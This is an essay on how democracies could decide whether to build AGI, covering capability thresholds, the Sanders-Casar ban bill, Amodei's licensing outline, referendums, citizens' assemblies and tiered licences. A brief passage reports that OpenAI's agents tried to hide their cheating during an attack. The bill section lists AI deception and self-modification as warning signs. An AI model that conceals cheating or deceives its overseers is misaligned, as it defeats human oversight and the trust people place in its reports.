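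Kapoor and colleagues don't rule out a sudden change. In a talk published as *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan said their framework holds "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", such as AI that repeatedly improves itself. He doubts that even this would suddenly put everyone out of work. Still, he and his colleagues take the possibility seriously and plan to test regularly whether AI can do open-ended AI research. A positive result would give them reason to reconsider their framework, and it would be a more useful trigger for a public decision than a company's announcement that it has built AGI.

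### If there is no single moment

Kapoor and Narayanan (2025) argue in *AGI is not a milestone* that no event will mark the arrival of AGI as clearly as a nuclear explosion shows that somebody has built a bomb. They say that no level of capability has special significance and that a system's effects depend on what people do with it, so they think people will be able to identify AGI only in retrospect. They also predicted that nobody would be able to act on a company's declaration of AGI. OpenAI's president announced in September 2026 that AGI had arrived, and the announcement fits that prediction reasonably well. By then, OpenAI and Microsoft had dropped the contract clause that would once have given the announcement consequences.

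If AGI arrives this way, the public might never get a good moment to say no. Suppose voters would accept a 5% risk of irreversible disaster in total, and each new model adds 0.2 percentage points. Every model looks acceptable compared with the one before it. The 26th takes the total past 5%, but anyone who objects to it will hear that it is hardly more dangerous than the 25th. Companies already reason like this when they say a model adds little to the danger from rivals' models.

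The remedy is to compare each model with a fixed standard instead of with the last model. People's judgement also matures gradually, but most countries still set a minimum voting age. A society could set several such thresholds for AI and require a new decision before developers crossed each one. The public could then approve development up to one threshold without approving anything beyond it, which suits people who would accept a more powerful system once it was safe.

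One weakness of a series of thresholds is that each yes creates customers, jobs and investments, and the people who benefit will oppose a no at the next threshold, as they did over Austria's finished reactor. The early thresholds therefore matter most, although the public will know less about AGI then than it will later.

The thresholds must also be low enough to allow for sudden jumps in ability. Suppose the public wants to refuse any system that would score 80 or more on a test of dangerous abilities. If a new model can score up to 15 points more than the last, and the test can underestimate a model by up to 10, the threshold has to be 80 − 15 − 10 = 55. If models can jump by 40 points and the test error is the same, the threshold has to be 30, which may be below the scores of systems people already use.

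Thresholds work best if Kapoor and Narayanan are right that AI advances gradually, because small steps leave room to stop. Sudden leaps would make thresholds unreliable. The Remote Labor Index measures useful work, not danger, but in Anthropic's November comparison, Claude Fable 5.2 scored about twice as high as the company's Claude Opus 5.5. Anyone who tested only the weaker model would have had no warning that the stronger one would cross a threshold set halfway between them.

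## How could a public make the decision?

Companies, legislators, voters or citizens chosen by lot could be asked whether AGI should be built. A government could also build the technology itself. The table compares these routes. The most important factors are who writes the question and what happens if the answer is no.

| Route | Who sets the agenda | Who can refuse | Usual speed | What it binds |
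|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company consultation | The company | The company | Months | Nothing, unless the company agrees |
| Legislation | Legislators | Legislators, often with a president | Months to years | Everyone in the country, until repeal |
| Referendum | A government or petitioners | Voters | A year or more | The government, if the law makes the result binding |
| Citizens' assembly | Whoever convenes it | Nobody, since it only recommends | Several months | Nothing by itself |
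| Public developer | The government that pays for it | That government | Years | Only its own projects |

### When a company asks

In May 2023 OpenAI offered ten grants of $100,000 each for experiments in "democratic inputs to AI". It wanted ways to decide what rules AI systems should follow, but said the results would not be binding for now. One winning team had members of the public help write guidelines on how a chatbot should handle medical advice, vaccines and wars. OpenAI then set up a team to collect public views. In 2025 OpenAI compared the judgements of about 1,000 people with its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, and rewrote some passages.

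In 2023 Anthropic and a nonprofit, the Collective Intelligence Project, asked about 1,000 Americans what principles a chatbot should follow. The participants proposed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on them. About half of the resulting list overlapped with Anthropic's own constitution for Claude, and the public put more weight on impartiality. Anthropic trained a small research model on the public's list. It did as well at language and mathematics as one trained on Anthropic's constitution, and showed less social bias. Anthropic later added one principle from the exercise, on disability rights, to the constitution for Claude 3. In January 2026 it replaced that constitution with a new one, which it could do without asking the participants.

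So ordinary people can write rules that work, and companies sometimes adopt them. But Garrison Lovely complains that people in such exercises are never asked whether to build AGI, and he is right about both companies. In Obsolete, he asked Dario Amodei whether any public would allow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, if a citizens' assembly or a referendum decided. A lab could ask 1,000 people whether to allow it and promise to follow their decision. No lab has done this, and a promise from one lab would not stop the others.

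### A bill that would say no

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. It would permanently ban superintelligence in the United States, pause work on other advanced AI and create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence. After the pause, any company that builds or sells advanced AI would need a charter from the department (Stan, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, 2026). Developers would also have to submit plans before they start and get approval before they deploy a system (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026). Congress would therefore make the decision on superintelligence itself and leave decisions about other advanced AI to the department.

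Sanders and Casar, the bill's sponsors, changed their definition of superintelligence in September. An early summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, included any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Their press release of 23 September, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, covers only a system that "exceeds" human performance across most domains. Stan reports that the bill follows the later version. Both versions would also ban any system capable of disempowering humanity.

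The change in wording could determine whether Claude Fable 5.2 is banned. It matched or beat professionals on 41.3% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index, which cover many kinds of work, so the early wording would probably ban it. It beat them on fewer than half, so the later wording might not. But neither version specifies which humans to compare an AI with. Most adults could not do these projects, and compared with them, Fable 5.2 might already exceed human performance in most domains.

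The later wording also bans more than the bill's title suggests. A system that met the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter would very likely exceed human performance in most domains, so the bill would ban what OpenAI set out to build as superintelligence. A system that only equalled a typical person would not be permanently banned but would need a charter under the bill.

Casar told reporters that the bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which Roll Call lists as the capacity to deceive humans, to modify their own functions or to help design weapons of mass destruction. Stan describes self-modification as a warning sign for the department to watch for, which is much milder than a ban. If Casar's description is right, this provision could cover more existing models than the definition of superintelligence does. OpenAI's agents tried to hide their cheating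 during the Hugging Face attack, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

The pause would cover systems that took 10²⁵ or more operations to train. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2.1 × 10²⁵. Its list, which runs to mid-2025, has 33 publicly disclosed models at or above the threshold, including some from France, China and Saudi Arabia. During the pause, an American company could not train a new model on the scale of GPT-4, but it could still train one like DeepSeek-R1, which reasons better than GPT-4 and took only about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. People would not automatically lose the chatbots they have, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (2026).

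The pause would begin at once and end when the department had its full staff and had issued clear rules. Depending on their view of AI, a president could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty or shorten it by quickly appointing people who would write lenient rules. The bill would also give the department a board of expert advisers, but ordinary citizens would have no say beyond their votes for Congress and the president.

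Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies could face a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) describes as forced dissolution. Prison may be the more useful threat, because an executive who could be imprisoned has a personal reason to be careful even when the possible damage far exceeds what the company could pay.

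Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. One of them, the Google DeepMind engineer Swante Scholz, said that an existential catastrophe was the "most likely outcome" of the current path, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. The same article says the bill is unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. It was still in committee when Tom's Guide described it. If Congress doesn't pass it by early January 2027, it will expire and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

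Even if the bill passed, a later Congress could repeal its "permanent" ban, so a public that refused superintelligence could still change its mind.

### Amodei's alternative

Amodei published his own outline for a law on 30 November. Companies would have to assess the risks of a frontier model before they trained it or used it internally. Government agencies, or testers they license, would check for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and the government could block training as well as release. An agency would also set capability levels that no model could exceed without matching safeguards, according to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026). States could adopt stricter rules, and companies that complied would still be liable for harm, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

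This would be far stronger than the White House Accord, which binds nobody. But it would give the public no way to refuse AGI itself. If a lab's safeguards were good enough, the agency would have no reason to reject the system, even if most citizens did not want it.

The proposal's most original part is a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a lab can use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. Even if AI models could eventually build their successors almost instantly, a 60-day wait would allow only about six generations a year, and a 90-day wait about four.

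But the rule would not limit how much each generation improved, and labs could keep working with their older models during the wait. If a lab now takes six months to produce a much better model, the wait would hardly slow the lab until AI had made its work two or three times faster. That supports an objection from Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI, who said nothing in the plan would stop progress from "dramatically accelerating", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). The agency could lengthen the wait, but it would have to notice the acceleration in time.

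David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of advisers on science and technology, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation to serve itself. He argued that large labs can absorb the fixed costs of compliance but companies with many small custom models cannot (VandeHei and Allen, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, 2026). Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) reports that in September he had told Amodei and Sam Altman that they were already the frontier and could slow down without anyone's permission.

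How much a law would burden small companies depends on its threshold. Hot Air quotes a critic who says Anthropic's sample legislation defines frontier models as those above 10²⁵ operations, about 1% of what today's leading models take. California and New York use 10²⁶. However, the framework Anthropic published in June would cover only developers that also have more than $500 million in AI revenue or spend more than $1 billion a year on research, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Few startups would meet this second test, so Sacks's complaint about costs is weak if the legislation keeps it.

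He is right that the labs could slow down by themselves, and Anthropic has done so, but its restraint doesn't bind a competitor who thinks the danger is exaggerated.

Other critics fear capture that leaves the rules too weak. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that nobody can reliably tell how dangerous a model will become, so case-by-case approval would let companies carry on "with a stamp of approval". Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal policy group, says Anthropic's lobbyists have so far supported only one federal bill, a draft of their own that would override some state laws (Common Dreams quotes all three).

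Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft left out some of what the company wants. In a statement quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, he wrote that the draft would let the Commerce Department ask a federal court to block a dangerous model with insufficient safeguards. This would give the department less power than requiring companies to get its permission, because it would have to persuade a judge. Bullock proposes a fair test, which is to have somebody write the strong bill Amodei describes and see whether Anthropic supports it.

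### How much buy-in is strong?

The October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence calls for a prohibition that would be lifted only with scientific consensus and "strong public buy-in", but it doesn't specify who would judge whether these conditions had been met. If the labs judged, the prohibition would do little to restrain them, so a law based on the statement would need a way to measure both conditions that people had agreed on in advance.

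An opinion poll is the cheapest option. A poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three percentage points, so a result of 52% would not establish a majority. Pollsters could question more people, but the result would still depend on how the question was worded, and it would not be binding. A vote in parliament could be binding, but members elected for their positions on the cost of living may not represent their voters' views on AI.

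Much of the decision would also rest with whoever set the required majority. In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey, 30% of Americans said nobody should ever develop superhuman AI. If they all kept that view and scientists' assurances persuaded everyone else, 70% would approve. That would narrowly meet a two-thirds requirement, but a three-quarters requirement would amount to a permanent ban.

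One workable version would require two votes a year apart, with at least 60% in favour each time. This would guard against approval in a burst of enthusiasm, such as after an AI cures a famous disease. Scientists would have to reach a consensus on the size of the risk before the first vote, because voters could not sensibly approve a risk that was still in dispute. Researchers employed by the AI labs should probably not count towards that consensus, or at least should not make up most of it, because many of them have a financial stake in the result.

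### Putting it to voters

Austria voted on the Zwentendorf nuclear plant after it was finished, but Switzerland voted on genetically modified crops at an earlier stage. Swiss campaigners can force a national vote on a constitutional change by collecting 100,000 signatures, so the government does not control what is put to a vote. In November 2005, 55.7% of voters approved a five-year moratorium on growing such crops commercially. The result was binding, and research remained legal.

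Parliament then extended the moratorium several times, so five years became at least twenty. Supporters of a pause on AGI might find that encouraging. It also matters to anyone who would vote for a short pause while scientists work on safety, because a temporary ban can stay in place after the evidence voters were waiting for has arrived.

In Britain's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union, voters chose between "remain" and "leave", and parliament then spent more than three years arguing about what kind of departure they had chosen. A vote on "AGI" would risk a similar dispute over what the wording meant. The Swiss voted on the text of a constitutional amendment, and a referendum on AI could likewise present a complete law, with its definitions and exceptions.

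The United States has no national referendum, but many states let citizens put laws on the ballot, including California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters. A California initiative could bind them there, but they could train their models in another state. California also has only about an eighth of the country's population.

### Choosing citizens by lot

A citizens' assembly could give people time to learn before they decide. Ireland's parliament asked one to consider abortion, which the constitution almost completely prohibited. Ninety-nine citizens, picked to resemble the population, met for five weekends between November 2016 and April 2017, with a judge as chair. They heard from doctors, lawyers, campaigners and women who had faced the decision. In the end, 64% of them favoured allowing abortion without restriction as to reason, a more liberal position than many politicians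 had expected. After a parliamentary committee considered the recommendations, 66.4% of voters backed removing the prohibition in a referendum in May 2018.

The Irish assembly had influence because politicians were willing to act on its recommendations. France's Citizens' Convention for Climate had less influence. President Macron promised in 2019 to pass on its proposals "without a filter", then rejected several of the 149 and weakened others. The members gave the government's response 3.3 out of 10. An assembly on AGI would need a legal guarantee of a response, such as a requirement that parliament vote on its recommendations by a fixed date.

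Speed is also a problem. About 26 months passed between the Irish assembly's first meeting and the new abortion law. If AI's time horizon doubled every four months over that long, it would grow about ninetyfold, and the members would have deliberated about systems that no longer mattered. But the five weekends took up only a small part of that time. A standing assembly whose members had already learned the basics could answer a new question within weeks.

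An assembly's judgment also depends on who picks the witnesses. The labs know the most about frontier models, but if they supplied most of the experts, members might hear a lot about how to build AGI safely and little about the case for not building it.

### A public developer

Seth Lazar and Alex Pascal want a publicly funded "public option" for AI research. Switzerland has tried something like it. In September 2025 two public universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a language model whose training data and methods anyone can inspect.

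Apertus has 70 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, or pieces of text. A common rule of thumb estimates training operations by multiplying these two figures together and then by six, which gives 6.3 × 10²⁴. That is below the threshold in the Sanders-Casar bill and less than a hundredth of the 10²⁷ attributed to today's leading models. The project showed that public institutions can build an open and useful model, but it has had little visible effect on what the frontier labs do.

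A government could spend enough to compete with AI companies, but public funding does not guarantee that the public decides whether to build AGI. The American government paid for the hydrogen bomb, and President Truman kept even the debate about it secret. A public developer would also be another builder with an interest in continuing to build AGI. The Los Angeles Times reports that Sanders has proposed a different form of public ownership, a national fund financed by a one-time tax on the stock of the largest AI companies. The fund would share out the profits of AGI, but a public that depended on those profits might find it harder to refuse AGI.

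Public ownership could give the public real control over AGI if the law barred everyone else from training the most powerful systems. Legislators could then stop AGI by refusing to fund it. But the law would also give one government a monopoly on AGI, which is what many people fear most.

### A licence, step by step

Combining these routes may work better than relying on any one of them. The American government has already improvised a sort of licensing. In spring 2026 the White House asked Anthropic not to expand access to its model Mythos. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* points out that the White House had no specific legal authority to block the model and no published threshold for doing so. Anthropic could in theory have ignored the request. A licensing law would at least let companies and citizens know who decides and on what grounds.

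Suppose Congress makes it illegal for anyone, including government laboratories, to train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations without a licence. Congress also decides how much danger is acceptable, for example no more than a 1-in-1,000 chance that a training run and the resulting model cause a catastrophe. These are choices about values, so elected representatives should make them and answer for them. Finally, Congress divides large training runs into tiers, each covering a tenfold range, and opens only the first, from 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ operations.

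A company then applies to train a model with 5 × 10²⁶ operations. An expert agency estimates the risk at between 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 500. The agency refuses the licence because the upper end of that range exceeds the limit, even though the middle estimate might not. The company improves its containment and security against theft, and the agency lowers its estimate to between 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 2,000. It then grants the licence. The agency doesn't consider whether the country needs another model, because Congress has already decided that for this tier.

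Nobody can know before training exactly what a model will be able to do, so the agency tests it at intervals and can halt the run if the model develops an unexpected ability. The company needs further approval before it uses the finished model to build a successor, and again before it releases the model.

Next the company wants to train a model with 3 × 10²⁷ operations. That tier is closed, so the agency cannot approve the application however safe it looks. An assembly of 150 citizens considers whether to open it. They hear what the agency learned from the first tier, and hear from the company, its critics and people whose jobs are at risk. Perhaps 90 of them favour opening the tier if the company pays into a fund for displaced workers. Congress has to vote within 60 days, and the tier stays closed unless both chambers and the president agree to open it.

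The hardest part would be estimating the risk. Engineers have no reliable way to show that a frontier model's chance of catastrophe is 1 in 2,000 rather than 1 in 20, and Westover and Sheffield object to case-by-case approval for this reason. But under this licence, a company that could not support its estimate would not get permission. If nobody could support one, the law would work as a moratorium until somebody did.

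Opening a tier would take seven months if an assembly met for five months and Congress then took two. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) estimated that training computation was growing 4.6 times a year. At that rate, the largest runs would reach a new tier about every 18 months, which leaves enough time. If better algorithms also triple the productivity of each operation every year, models gain a tier's worth of capability in under 11 months. The process could still keep up, but only if the assembly began work before a company applied. The agency would also have to keep lowering the boundaries between tiers.

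The threshold also determines how much work the agency has. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 103 and 306 models above 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028. Epoch AI expected about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030, or roughly 60 new ones a year. If ten specialists spent three months on each, the agency would need about 150 specialists, who would be hard to recruit at government salaries. Most would probably have worked for a lab or hope to, and regulators usually come to share an industry's views through such ties.

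The agency could also fail if the people in charge did not want it to work. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill from Representatives Trahan and Obernolte, would license the biggest developers and create an emergency power to shut systems down. But it relies on one Commerce Department official. If that official chose not to enforce the law, nobody else could, because the bill would permanently override the states' own rules, as Mowshowitz observes in *AI #179 Part 2*.

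If a company needs a licence before it can train a model, training stays illegal when an official fails to act, but an official could still approve every application. To guard against this, Congress could let states and citizens challenge licences in court, and have the agency assign outside evaluators so that companies can't choose their own. Each licence should also expire after a few years. The law itself should not expire, because if Congress deadlocked over renewing it, unlicensed training would become legal again without a vote.
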